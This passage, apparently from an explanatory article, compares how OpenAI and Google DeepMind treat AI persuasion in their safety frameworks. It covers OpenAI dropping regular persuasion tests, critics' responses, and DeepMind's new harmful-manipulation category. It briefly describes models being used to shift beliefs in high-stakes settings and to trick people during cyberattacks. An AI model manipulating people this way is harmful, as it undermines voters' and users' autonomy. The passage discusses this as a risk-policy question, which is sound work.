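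Of the criteria, AI persuasion probably fits the definition of severe harm least well, because a manipulated election could do enormous damage without causing a countable number of deaths or a measurable financial loss. It is less clear whether persuasion meets the fifth criterion, because most of the measured effect on opinions fades within months, but an election result stands for years.

Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a question for society and regulators. That fits the situational view, since laws and platforms can affect reach in ways that changes to a model can't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion one of its "research categories", which cover abilities it studies but doesn't yet formally track. The category for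 long-range autonomy does include some persuasion, though, since it covers tricking people during a cyberattack.

OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are, but dropping the regular tests makes forecasting harder. Forecasters would need comparable results for every new model to distinguish growth from saturation. A company can collect those results even if it thinks the solutions lie elsewhere.

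Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. The definition, which Winsome Marketing quotes, covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm. It refers to change over a person's interactions with the model, so it could also cover gradual influence.
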